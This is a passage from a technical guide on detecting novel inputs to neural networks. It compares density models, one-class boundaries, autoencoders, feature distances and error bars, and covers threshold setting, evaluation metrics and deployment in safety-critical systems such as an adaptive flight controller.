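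5. Flag the input if its score is higher than that of every training input.

Without the rescaling, the measurement with the largest numbers would dominate the distance, because the raw units differ by several orders of magnitude. Chen and colleagues also point out that a trade show or a police chase could trigger the alarm. An operator may want to know about those events too, but the alarm alone does not identify the cause.

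### Secondary networks

In *Computing confidence measures and marking unreliable predictions by estimating input data densities*, Kindermann, Lewandowski and colleagues (1999) ran three networks of the same type side by side. One made the prediction, another predicted its absolute error, and the third estimated the input density. They trained the third to output 1 for every training input and 0 for random vectors.

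This works because the best output under squared error is the average target. With N training inputs of density p(x) and R random vectors of density q(x), that average is

Np(x) / (Np(x) + Rq(x))

The output therefore shows how dense the training data are compared with the random vectors. If q is constant, the output increases with p(x).

The random vectors are hard to choose when there are many sensors. Suppose the training data occupy the middle half of each of 12 sensor ranges. Of 10,000 vectors drawn uniformly from the full ranges, only about two land in that central region, so the network trains on almost no examples of impossible combinations there. Outside the box that holds the random vectors, it extrapolates like any other network. Far from the box, a ReLU version usually becomes certain of one answer, as Hein and colleagues proved for classifiers, and that answer could be "familiar".

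The error network has the same limits as a learned noise estimate. It can show where the fit is poor in regions covered by the training data, especially if it is trained on errors from held-out examples, but its estimate for a novel input is only an extrapolation.

A network can also model normal behaviour over time. *Novelty detection for the identification of abnormalities* introduces a neural network predictor for this purpose in a study of jet-engine vibration. In the version Hodge and Austin describe, the network predicts the next value from the previous n values, and the system alerts an operator if the actual value is very different. This assumes that recent values are enough to predict the next one, so an outside influence on the engine, such as a change of throttle, could cause a false alarm.

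### One-class boundaries

If the system only has to accept or reject inputs, the engineer can estimate a boundary without estimating the density. In the approach of *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, the engineer first decides what fraction of familiar inputs may fall outside. Training then finds a function of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(xᵢ, x) − ρ

which is positive inside the boundary and negative outside. Most of the coefficients aᵢ are zero. Hodge and Austin put the number of training points that such methods need to store at often less than 10 per cent of the data set, although finding them takes a lot of computation.

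With a Gaussian kernel K, the sum shrinks to zero far from the data and f(x) approaches −ρ. The score levels off, as an error bar can, but it stays on the "novel" side of the boundary because ρ is positive. The kernel width has to be chosen as carefully as h. A very narrow kernel encloses each training point in its own small region, and a very wide one encloses all the clusters in a single region.

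### Reconstruction error

Another kind of check compresses the input, reconstructs it and measures what was lost. *A Real-Time Novelty Detector for a Mobile Robot* calls the Kohonen novelty filter the best-known novelty detector. This filter is an autoencoder, and the difference between its input and output shows which parts of the input are new.

The linear version uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training data vary most. The engineer keeps the first few, projects each input onto them, and uses the length of the remainder as the score. Hodge and Austin cite a recommendation to keep enough directions to cover at least 85 per cent of the variance. The omitted directions matter just as much for a safety check, because the score measures the input's distance along them.

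With the two correlated pressure sensors, the check would keep the direction in which both readings rise together. The reading (2, −2) then has a remainder of 2.8, about nine times the usual size. But (100, 100) has no remainder, because it lies exactly along the kept direction. Chen and colleagues instead summed the absolute values of the first few components. This score detects (100, 100) but is zero for (2, −2). The Mahalanobis distance detects both readings.

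A nonlinear autoencoder can follow curved sheets like those in the oil data. If its narrow middle layer uses tanh units and its output layer is linear, every reconstruction stays within a bounded region because the tanh units saturate. The reconstruction error must therefore grow as the input moves far away, even though the same saturation flattens an error bar. An autoencoder built from ReLU units has no such limit, so it may reconstruct some distant inputs accurately.

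### Distances inside the network

For images, engineers usually compare hidden activities instead of pixels. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record the range of values each monitored neuron takes during training, then issue a warning at run time if an input pushes a neuron outside that range. *Into the Unknown* (2020) calls such monitors purely qualitative because they only give a yes or no, and introduces an adaptive, distance-based version. It also notes that examining the distribution of the inputs themselves takes more computation at run time.

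Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, recorded only which units in the last ReLU layer were on or off for each training input. For a new input, they counted how many units differed from each stored pattern, gave similar patterns more weight, and added up the weights to get a density. Their final score also includes the network's errors on training inputs with similar patterns.

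In tests on networks trained on small photographs, with house numbers as the novel images, this score ranked a random house number as more novel than a random familiar photograph 89 per cent of the time for one network and 92 per cent for another. The largest class probability did so 85 and 86 per cent of the time. A score based on distance in feature space may work on one network and fail on another. Distance to the nearest class ranked the images correctly 81 per cent of the time on one of these networks but only 46 per cent on the other, which is worse than guessing.

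This score also levels off far from the data, because the on-off pattern stops changing once a ray stays within one linear piece. The ray test is as useful for these checks as for error bars.

Measuring distances between features cannot recover information that the hidden layers have removed, such as the overall pressure in the valve example. A density model of the two raw pressures would detect a fault that raised both readings, if the training data never included such high pressures.

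### Building the density into a classifier

For the antenna monitor, which had no label for unknown conditions, Smyth proposed adding a density model to the classifier and combining the two with Bayes' rule. Let p(x) be the density of data from the known conditions, q(x) an assumed density for everything else, and π the prior probability that an input comes from a known condition. Then

P(known | x) = πp(x) / (πp(x) + (1 − π)q(x))

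The monitor multiplies each of the classifier's probabilities by this number and assigns the remaining probability to "unknown". It could then have put the large transients in that category instead of reporting them as a known fault. Smyth's method requires the engineer to choose q and π from little or no data.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, use a similar combination to guarantee low confidence. They model p and q as mixtures of Gaussians, and instead of adding an "unknown" class they divide the unknown probability equally among the C classes:

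P(class | x) = P(known | x) × network's probability + (1 − P(known | x)) / C

The network's own probability can never exceed 1, so the confidence is at most

P(known | x) + (1 − P(known | x)) / C

however the network behaves at x. If the widest Gaussian in q is wider than every Gaussian in p, then p(x)/q(x) goes to zero far from the data. P(known | x) goes to zero with it, and the confidence falls to 1/C. This holds for ReLU networks, which would otherwise become certain.

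Suppose there are two classes, p is the Gaussian fitted earlier to −1, 0 and 1, q has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and π is one half. The confidence cannot exceed 96 per cent at x = 0, 93 per cent at x = 1 or 51 per cent at x = 3. By x = 10 it is practically 50 per cent.

The same bound can cover a whole neighbourhood, such as every input within 1 unit of x = 5. In that interval p is highest at 4 and q is lowest at 6, so the ratio is at most p(4)/q(6), or about 0.00009. This keeps the confidence below 50.01 per cent throughout. In higher dimensions, the neighbourhood is a ball, and the triangle inequality gives the smallest and largest distances from its points to the centre of each Gaussian. The rest of the calculation is the same.

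Such a certificate covers every small change an adversary could make to a novel input. Meinke and Hein report that leading detectors failed under the worst of these changes, while their own model kept its guarantee and did as well as those detectors on ordinary tests. But if the density models make p(x) high compared with q(x) at a novel image, the bound is close to 1 and gives no protection.

### Why densities fail on images

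*Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) cites Bishop's density method but argues that such methods typically do not scale to the high-dimensional data common in deep learning. Having too few examples is part of the problem, but even a perfectly fitted density can fail.

Suppose that, after rescaling, the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph vary independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A familiar image then has a squared distance from the mean of about 3,072, give or take 78, while a uniform image with every value at its mean has a squared distance of zero. The uniform image looks nothing like the training images, but its negative log density is about 1,536 lower than theirs, so the check scores it as the most familiar image possible. The density is highest at the mean, but there is so little volume nearby that real images almost never occur there.

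At the density of a typical image in this example, the limit on the accepted volume is about e^4359, which is too large to exclude novel images.

The same thing can happen with real pictures. If novel images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.8, their squared distance is about 1,966, and nearly all of them score as more familiar than the training images. This may happen with house numbers, because they are smoother and less varied than photographs of animals and vehicles.

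Ji and colleagues also tested a deep generative model, a neural network trained to estimate the density of the photographs. It ranked a random house number as more novel than a random familiar photograph only 8.4 per cent of the time. For photographs of other kinds of object, the figure was 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute such failures to the fact that density models often rely more on low-level statistics than on the content of an image.

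An obvious remedy is to flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. This would catch the uniform image but would not help much with the photographs of other objects, because their densities overlap almost completely with those of photographs of familiar objects. Another remedy, which Järve and colleagues attribute to Goodier and Campbell, corrects the density for the image's complexity.

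### Density depends on the units

Density also changes when we change how we measure the input. Suppose flow readings have density e^(−x). A reading of 0.2 has density 0.82 and a reading of 1 has density 0.37, so 1 looks more novel. If the engineer records the logarithm of the same flows instead, we multiply each density by x. This gives 0.16 and 0.37, so 0.2 now looks more novel.

Järve and colleagues explain that thresholding the density p(x) is optimal when the density of novel inputs, q(x), is constant. By a theorem of Neyman and Pearson, the best score for separating two known distributions is the ratio of their densities, which here is q(x)/p(x). When q is constant, this ratio ranks inputs in the same order as 1/p(x). Järve and colleagues credit Bishop with an earlier version of this result.

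Choosing the units therefore means guessing where novel inputs will occur. A density check on the raw flow assumes that they are spread evenly over flows, and a check on the logarithm assumes an even spread over orders of magnitude. Kindermann and colleagues make this guess explicit with random vectors, as do Smyth, and Meinke and Hein, with background densities. Engineers who know how a sensor tends to fail can give the background density q more weight at the readings a failing sensor would produce.

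### Diffusion models on hidden features

Järve and colleagues suspected that deep density models fail because they work on pixels, so they trained a diffusion model on the hidden features of an already trained image classifier. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been gradually added to data. Its noise estimates also define a smooth path from any feature vector to a point in a standard Gaussian. The log density of the original features is the log density of that endpoint under the Gaussian, plus a correction for how much the path stretches or compresses the space around it.

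They tested this density and the density of the endpoint alone. The table shows how often, in per cent, a random novel image ranked above a random familiar one. The small photographs came from ten classes and the larger ones from 200.

| Score | Small photographs, similar novel images | Small photographs, very different novel images | Larger photographs, similar novel images | Larger photographs, very different novel images |
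|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion density | 87 | 92 | 52 | 64 |
| Endpoint density | 89 | 93 | 59 | 71 |
| Single Gaussian | 69 | 75 | 71 | 77 |
| Gaussian mixture | 63 | 65 | 65 | 66 |
| Kernel density | 60 | 61 | 51 | 51 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91 | 93 | 82 | 93 |
| Largest class probability, temperature-scaled | 88 | 91 | 84 | 91 |

On the small photographs, the results support their suspicion. With house numbers as the novel images, the diffusion density scored 93 per cent and the pixel-based model that Ji and colleagues tested scored 8.4 per cent. The two studies used different kinds of density model, so the features may not explain the whole difference.

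On the larger photographs, the diffusion density did little better than guessing when the novel images were similar to the training images, and a single Gaussian beat it. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes or badly trained. An engineer could easily make either mistake and wouldn't notice it without novel images to test on.

Nearest neighbours matched or beat both densities in every column and needed no training. On a data-centre graphics processor, the diffusion model took about 200 minutes to train on the small photographs and 1,130 on the larger ones. Computing each density also takes 50 integration steps, each of which runs the diffusion model several times. Nearest neighbours is the better starting point for a practical check on hidden features.

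None of these scores is guaranteed to catch every novel input. Järve and colleagues cite a theorem by Fang and colleagues that no method can learn to detect every kind of novel input perfectly from familiar data alone.

### Combining an input check with error bars

Bishop argued in 1995 that assessing a network's reliability requires understanding the input density, the uncertainty in the weights and the noise in the targets. An input check covers the input density, but it takes every sensor into account, whether or not the network uses it. Error bars respond to the inputs the network uses and may not widen when only the other inputs are unusual.

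Suppose a system has 100 sensors that vary independently in the training data, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network has learned a single feature, the sum of the first 16 readings divided by 4, which also has standard deviation 1. The density score is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the whole input. The error bar uses only the last layer, with plenty of data and a negligible prior, so the weight variance is σ²/N times (1 + feature²).

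In one novel input, the first 16 sensors all read 1 and the rest are typical. In another, sensor 50 reads 8 and the rest are typical.

| Input | Density score | Weight variance, in units of σ²/N |
|---|---|---|
| Average familiar input | 100 | 2 |
| Level that 95% of familiar inputs stay below | 124 | 4.8 |
| First 16 sensors all read 1 | 100 | 17 |
| Sensor 50 reads 8 | 163 | 2 |

The density check misses the input with 16 slightly high readings because its score is exactly average. Range limits also miss it, since a reading of 1 is normal for any one sensor. But the network's feature is 4 for this input, and only about one familiar input in 16,000 gives a value above 4 or below −4. The network is therefore extrapolating, and its error bar widens.

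The error bar misses the fault in sensor 50 because the network ignores that sensor. The prediction may still be right. But if sensor 50 measures a coolant temperature that was nearly constant in the training data, the network could not have learned that overheating matters, and only the density check gives a warning.

Two checks help only if they use different information. In a regression network with a constant term and a negligible prior, the last-layer weight variance is exactly

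(σ²/N)(1 + D²)

where D is the Mahalanobis distance of the last-layer features, with the covariance computed from the training data. The two scores always rank inputs in the same order, so an engineer who adds this distance to a last-layer error bar gains nothing. A density check on the raw inputs would add information, as would an error bar computed over all the layers.

For a system with a dozen or so sensors, a Gaussian mixture on the raw readings works well alongside the error bar. For images, the engineer can combine the variance of the raw outputs with a nearest-neighbour distance on the features, and add range limits on simple properties such as brightness and contrast. Those limits need almost no computation and would catch the blank or uniform images that can pass as familiar under both density models and ReLU error bars.

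It is safer to give each check its own threshold and raise the alarm if any of them triggers than to add the scores. The scores have different units, and in a sum a very low density score could cancel out a wide error bar. Separate alarms produce more false alarms in total, but the operator can see whether the input is strange or the network's prediction is uncertain.

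## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the check

To set the threshold, an engineer needs data from normal operation that nobody used to train the network, fit a density model or choose α and β. To test the check, the engineer also needs novel inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the novelty score of every held-out normal input.
2. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, which is the fraction of normal inputs the system may reject.
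3. Set the threshold so that this fraction of the held-out scores lies above it.
4. Measure the detection rate, which is the fraction of novel inputs that trigger the alarm, on novel inputs that played no part in designing the score or choosing the threshold.

The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on how often the system makes a decision. Smyth's antenna monitor classified a new window of data every four seconds, or 21,600 a day. At a rate of 1 per cent, it would raise 216 false alarms a day. Limiting it to one a day would require a rate of about 0.005 per cent, and estimating a rate that low takes many days of normal data.

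Scores on the training data are usually too low to use in step 3, because each training input lowers the weight variance at its own position. A threshold based on them would cause more false alarms than planned.

Splitting the records at random can cause the same problem, because neighbouring windows from one sensor are nearly identical and may end up on opposite sides of the split. Holding out whole days, journeys or machines is safer.

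The threshold is also an estimate. If the engineer sets it at the tenth-highest of 1,000 independent scores, the actual false-alarm rate is probably between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. When a system uses two checks, each with a rate of 1 per cent, the combined rate can be anywhere from 1 to 2 per cent, so the engineer should measure the combined rate directly.

### Measures of detection

Several earlier results gave the chance that a score ranks a random novel input above a random familiar one. This number is usually called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this area equals that chance. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

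Another common measure is the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection, often written FPR95. We lower the threshold until it catches 95 per cent of the novel inputs, then calculate the percentage of normal inputs above it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems trained by reinforcement learning, uses this definition. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) uses nearly the same label for the percentage of novel images wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of normal images.

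The two definitions can rank detectors in opposite orders. Suppose normal inputs have Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Detector A gives novel inputs a mean score of 1.9 with a standard deviation of 1, and detector B gives them a mean score of 3 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| False alarms at 95% detection | 40% | 61% |
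| Novel inputs accepted when 95% of normal inputs pass | 40% | 25% |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 33% | 63% |

B catches nearly twice as many novel inputs at a threshold someone might use, but it scores worse on FPR95 as usually defined. The most useful figure is therefore the detection rate at the system's own threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* points out that a deployed detector has only one threshold, and reports that for harder anomalies, the best detector depended on whether the measure was AUROC, false alarms or the delay before detection.

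Setting the threshold to detect more than 95 per cent of novel inputs can cause many false alarms. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a data set of 3.1 million images, most methods falsely flagged more than 30 per cent of normal images when set to detect 99 per cent of novel ones, even for the easiest kinds of novel image.

### When novel inputs are rare

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is novel, and the check flags 95 per cent of novel inputs and 5 per cent of normal ones. A million inputs then include 100 novel ones, of which the check flags 95. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 normal inputs. That is about 526 false alarms for each true one, so an operator would soon stop paying attention to them.

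To get as many true alarms as false ones at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.0095 per cent, or about one normal input in 10,500.

AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common novel inputs are. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when novel inputs are rare, and recommends also using a measure based on precision, the fraction of alarms that are true. Precision depends on the mix of inputs in the test. It is 0.19 per cent here, but would be 95 per cent for the same check on a test set with equal numbers of normal and novel inputs.

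A broken sensor usually stays broken, so the system can wait for three alarms in a row. If alarms on successive windows were independent, this would reduce a 5 per cent false-alarm rate to 0.0125 per cent, but it would also reduce the detection rate from 95 to 86 per cent. The three windows would take 12 seconds in the antenna monitor. In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs, because an odd but harmless condition can last for several windows, so the false-alarm rate will fall by less. The engineer should measure the actual reduction on continuous recordings.

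### How many novel inputs to test

If the check misses a fraction p of novel inputs, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A test with no misses therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 3/n. With 300 trials the limit is 1 per cent, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials.

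The trials must be independent. Three hundred windows recorded after a single sensor failure provide little more evidence than one trial. If the engineer tests ten separate failures and the check catches them all, the miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of novelty in the test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* compared this problem with sampling error by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of several novel sets and measuring the share of images the detectors wrongly accepted. The standard deviation between subsets of the same set was 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, while the spread between different novel sets was 12.7 to 16.4 points. An engineer who already has several hundred test inputs will usually learn more by adding a new kind of fault than by collecting more examples of an old one.

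### Why good coverage is not enough

Engineers often test error bars by their coverage, the percentage of test targets that fall within the predicted interval. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the prediction should contain about 95 per cent of the targets. Coverage on normal data does not show whether the error bars widen for novel inputs, because an interval that is equally wide everywhere can have perfect coverage.

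In the earlier example with 200 effective weights, the weight variance averaged 2 per cent of the noise variance. If we deleted it from the error bars, coverage would fall only from 95 to about 94.8 per cent, but the system would lose its novelty score. Adding rare novel inputs to the test would not help much. If 1 input in 10,000 is novel and the interval for every novel input misses its target, coverage falls only from 95 to 94.99 per cent.

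In *Confidence Estimation Methods for Neural Networks*, Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray used coverage to compare three methods. One fitted the noise by maximum likelihood and another by the approximate Bayesian method of Bishop and Qazaz. Both added a weight variance from the Taylor expansion. The third was the bootstrap, which trains several networks, each on a different random resample of the data, and measures how much their predictions differ.

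The artificial problem had five inputs and 120 training examples. The data were about twice as dense where the noise was low, average or high, depending on the version. The Bayesian method had better coverage than maximum likelihood, especially when data were scarce in the noisy region. The bootstrap intervals consistently covered too many targets. Using the Gauss-Newton Hessian instead of the full one did not make the results significantly worse.

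A test on real data used 554 measurements of paper curl, a quality that a paper mill can measure only after manufacture. Allowing the noise to vary with the eight inputs hardly changed the coverage. But with only 185 test examples, the measured coverage would vary by about three percentage points either way by chance, so the test could not have detected a small difference.

Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that coverage reflects only the average size of the intervals, not whether the wide ones belong to the inaccurate predictions. Their results help in choosing a prediction interval for normal operation. The results do not show which method would detect novel inputs, because the artificial test inputs came from the same range as the training inputs.

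### Error bars on a car engine

Lowe and Zapart (1998), in *Point-wise Confidence Interval Estimation by Neural Networks*, compared Bayesian error bars, Gaussian process error bars and what they call predictive error bars. For the predictive error bars, they trained a network as usual, then trained a second output on the same hidden units to predict the squared error. This second output is similar to the error network of Kindermann and colleagues.

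Lowe and Zapart began with a sine curve that had more data near the origin and noise only in the middle. The Bayesian error bars widened where data were sparse, but were also too wide in places with plenty of data and no noise, because the method used a single noise level for all inputs. The Gaussian process error bars were too narrow in the noisy region. The predictive error bars followed the noise well and were narrow where there was no noise, including where data were sparse. Lowe and Zapart count this as a success, but it would be a failure in a novelty check, where sparse data should raise the score.

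The main application was engine control. Production controllers look up the ignition timing and air-fuel ratio in tables indexed by engine load and speed, and a network could replace these tables with smooth surfaces. Lowe and Zapart fitted a 16 × 16 air-fuel table. The Bayesian and Gaussian process error bars were fairly uniform, while the predictive error bars were wider where the table changed rapidly. Lowe and Zapart preferred the predictive error bars, partly because they needed the least computation in a system that must respond within tens of milliseconds.

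However, the 256 training points were evenly spaced, so a weight variance that reflects data density should be nearly uniform throughout the table. The result is a fair reason to prefer predictive error bars as intervals, but it is not evidence against using the Bayesian ones as a novelty score.

Lowe and Zapart drove an instrumented car around town and compared the actual ignition timing with a network's predictions and predictive error bars. The agreement was very good except at idle, when the real controller switches to a separate table. Idle was a novel input for the network, which had no training data from those conditions.

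This test used only the predictive error bars, so we do not know whether the Bayesian ones would have widened at idle. If the network used Gaussian bumps, as in the sine example, the Bayesian error bars might even have narrowed. The paper also warns that the predicted squared error may become negative when an overtrained network extrapolates. A simple limit on load and speed would have caught the problem, because the production controller already switches tables when they fall below a threshold.

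### Paven's test of error-bar size

A specification may limit how wide the error bars can be. In Paven's example, they must not exceed 1 per cent of the predicted value when a temperature is above 100 °C, or 5 per cent otherwise. A small test set may not include the places where the network breaks this limit, so Paven proposed testing it on artificial points:

1. Choose a set of inputs that covers the region where the system operates.
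2. For each input, find its few nearest neighbours and compute their average spacing along each input variable.
3. Generate many new points by adding Gaussian noise to each variable, with a standard deviation of half that spacing.
4. Compute the error bar at every new point and compare it with the limit.

The test needs no targets, so the engineer can generate as many points as the computer can handle. Drawing the points from a density model instead, which Paven considered, would make the test too optimistic because it would rarely produce points in sparse regions, where error bars are typically widest.

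The procedure assumes that a separate test has already shown the error bars to be valid. A network with saturated error bars can pass easily. In the tanh example, the error bar never exceeds 0.148, so the network would meet any limit above that, however wrong its predictions were.

The same artificial points can help an engineer look for false alarms. Many of them fall between training inputs, and an alarm there may mean that the system will reject ordinary operating conditions. But the noise is added to each variable independently, so it can create impossible combinations of readings. In the oil-flow data, which lie on thin sheets in 12 dimensions, nearly all the artificial points would lie off the sheets, so alarms on them would be correct.

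### Whether the last layer is enough

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* that error bars computed from only the last layer are about as good as those computed from all layers.

In the theoretical part of their argument, they calculated the evidence, the quantity MacKay used to set α and β, for very large networks with random weights. The last layer was at a disadvantage only when training examples greatly outnumbered the units in each layer. In experiments with small networks, this disadvantage disappeared after training.

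For image classifiers, the method starts several copies of the linearized network from random weights and briefly trains each one to reproduce the original network's outputs on the training data. The remaining disagreement between copies measures the uncertainty. This assumes zero noise, so the method is close to the kernel posterior. A last layer usually has fewer weights than there are training examples, so full training could remove all the disagreement. Some disagreement remains because brief training hardly changes the weights along directions that the data determine weakly.

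The table gives the AUROC for detecting novel images when the score is the variance of the predicted class's probability. It also includes an ordinary last-layer Laplace approximation and a deep ensemble.

| Familiar images | Novel images | All layers | Last layer | Last-layer Laplace | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 other classes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
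| Photographs, 100 classes | Photographs, 10 other classes | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Large photographs, 1,000 classes | Plants | 0.80 | 0.77 | not run | not run |

In the test on ten classes of photographs, the last-layer version took 34 seconds, the all-layer version took 7 minutes 36 seconds, and the ensemble took almost 48 hours.

The all-layer version detected novel inputs slightly better in six of the eight image tests. When Wilson and colleagues used mutual information as the score, it was at least as good in seven. The last-layer version did slightly better on average at a different task, finding familiar images that the network had misclassified. Using only the last layer may therefore make detection slightly worse, but usually not by enough to justify 13 times the computing time for all layers.

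These AUROCs are also higher than a deployed check would achieve, because Wilson and colleagues compared novel images only with familiar images that the network had classified correctly. They argue that a misclassified image ought to have a high variance, so including it would unfairly lower the result. But in deployment, an alarm on a misclassified familiar image still counts towards the false-alarm rate. The 100-class network was only 75 per cent accurate. If its misclassified images scored like novel ones, the last layer's AUROC would fall from 0.84 to about 0.75.

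All the novel images in the table were at ordinary distances from the training data, so a last-layer check still needs the ray test, preferably on the raw outputs.

### Error bars on text

In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) tested novelty detection on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model. They fine-tuned it with LoRA to classify reviews by sentiment or news stories by topic, and applied a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights.

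They wanted to choose the prior variance before fine-tuning. All the training labels depend on the same unknown change in the weights, so the pretrained model's errors on two examples should be related if their output gradients are similar. The larger the prior variance, the stronger this relation. If rₙ is the pretrained model's error on example n and gₙ is its output gradient there, least squares gives

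prior variance of each weight change ≈ Σ rₙrₘ(gₙᵀgₘ) / Σ (gₙᵀgₘ)²

where both sums run over pairs of different examples. The estimate took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for the fine-tuning.

They used mutual information as the novelty score and trained on 64 to 4,096 examples. The novel inputs were news stories for the models trained on reviews and film reviews for the model trained on news. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.81 for the review models and 0.83 to 0.90 for the news model.

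On the review tasks, the new estimate did better than the evidence in all 34 runs and better than a search on validation data in 30. On the news task, the search was ahead by 0.01 to 0.02, and the evidence did best with 4,096 examples. In each run the methods used the same fine-tuned weights and differed only in the prior, so the prior affects novelty detection as well as the width of the intervals.

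Detection is modest, given how different news stories are from reviews. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.80 would mean catching only about a third of the novel texts at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and an AUROC of 0.90 would mean catching 57 per cent. The experiments did not include a separate input check, such as one based on word frequencies, which might have done better on such an easy distinction.

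### Error bars against feature distances

On images, the main competitors to error bars are scores that measure distances between hidden features. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared several methods on a network trained on ten classes of small photographs. The novel inputs were house numbers, photographs of other objects and random noise. The average AUROC was 0.883 for a deep ensemble, 0.897 for the distance to the nearest training features, and 0.948 for a new method based on Mahalanobis distances in two layers.

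The last figure is not comparable with the others. Ray trained the final stage of the new method on 5,000 of the house-number images, then used the remaining house numbers as one of the three novel sets. This breaks the rule in step 4, because the training included examples of that kind of novel input. The fairer comparison is between the ensemble and the nearest-neighbour distance, whose figures were almost equal.

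Nearest neighbours also did well in the tests by Järve and colleagues, and it is a sensible baseline for any error bar on images. In *ICONIC-444*, though, the performance of nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores differed substantially between two architectures. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) notes that in earlier evaluations Mahalanobis scores failed on some novel inputs, including simple synthetic ones.

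*MahaVar* (2026) describes improving Mahalanobis scores by rescaling every feature vector to length 1 so that the features fit a Gaussian better. This discards the vector's length, which may be informative, since Kang and colleagues found that hidden activities shrank as images became more distorted.

No method is consistently best, so an engineer should compare an error bar and a feature distance on the actual network, using the same held-out data and false-alarm rate.

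### What benchmarks leave out

The choice of novel inputs for the test can decide which method performs better. In the earlier example with 100 sensors, the density check would do better if every novel input had a large fault in an unused sensor, and the error bar would do better if the first 16 sensors all read slightly high. An engineer should report the detection rate separately for each kind of fault, because an average depends mostly on how many examples of each kind were in the test.

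Some novel sets also contain normal inputs by mistake. *ICONIC-444* reports this problem in the sets commonly used with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If a tenth of the images in a novel set are normal, even a perfect detector has an expected AUROC of 0.95.

Benchmarks usually count every novel input equally, whether or not the network gets it wrong. A slightly brighter image may be unlike any in the training data, but the network may still classify it correctly. Suppose a check catches 90 of 100 novel inputs, and the network is badly wrong on 12 of the 100. If the check misses 8 of those 12, its detection rate is 90 per cent overall but only 33 per cent on the inputs the network gets badly wrong. An engineer can easily obtain both figures on a test rig, where the right answer can be measured.

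A method that is good at detecting novel inputs may be poor at finding the network's mistakes on familiar ones. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well they detected novel images and by how well they identified avoidable error on familiar ones. They defined avoidable error as the network's expected error minus that of the best possible predictor, and estimated it using photographs each labelled by about fifty people. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.18 when the novel images resembled the familiar ones and 0.04 when they were very different. The correlations were higher, 0.64 and 0.47, for a network that estimated people's ages from their faces.

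Those mistakes can easily outnumber the errors on novel inputs. If a network is wrong on 2 per cent of normal inputs and 1 input in 10,000 is novel, a perfect novelty check would remove at most about one error in 200. The errors it removed might be the most dangerous, but the engineer would still have to measure and control the other 199 by other means.

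## Using novelty checks in safety-critical systems

A novelty check makes a system safer only if the system can respond to an alarm in time and has a fallback that is better than using the network's output. At each time step, the system reads its sensors, computes a novelty score, compares it with the threshold, and uses either the network's output or the fallback. It should also log what happened.

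### From the sensor to the decision

Software often cleans sensor readings before passing them to the network, for example by clipping them to their normal range or replacing missing ones with the training average. If the check receives only the cleaned readings, a broken sensor can look ordinary. In the tanh example, suppose the threshold on the weight variance is 0.010 and the software clips every input to the range from −1 to 1. A faulty reading of 300 becomes 1, gets a score of 0.0083 and passes. Range limits should therefore apply to the raw readings. The error bar has to use the same cleaned input as the network, so the cleaning software should report every reading it changes.

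The comparison with the threshold can also go wrong. When a fault makes the score impossible to calculate, most programming languages return a special value called NaN ("not a number"). Testing whether NaN is greater than the threshold always gives false, so a check that raises the alarm only for scores above the threshold would accept the input. It is safer for the system to use the network only if a valid score has arrived on time and is at or below the threshold.

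The fallback needs reliable inputs. If a temperature sensor breaks and the simpler controller uses the same sensor, switching to that controller does not remove the fault.

### Delay

NASA tested a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that learned during flight and corrected the controls after a failure, such as a jammed tail surface. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the monitors that could disconnect the network. They checked the aircraft's state and the network's commands against limits and did not use error bars, but a novelty check must also act in time.

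The network ran on a single processor with no backup. The engineers worried most that it might suddenly command a control surface to move a long way and stay there. They first set limits on quantities such as angle of attack (−4 to 12 degrees), speed (Mach 0.55 to 0.95) and altitude (15,000 to 35,000 feet). If any quantity went outside its limits, the aircraft returned to its conventional control laws.

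The monitor reacted too slowly. When the engineers inserted a faulty command to pitch the nose up, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the monitor never disconnected the network because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit.

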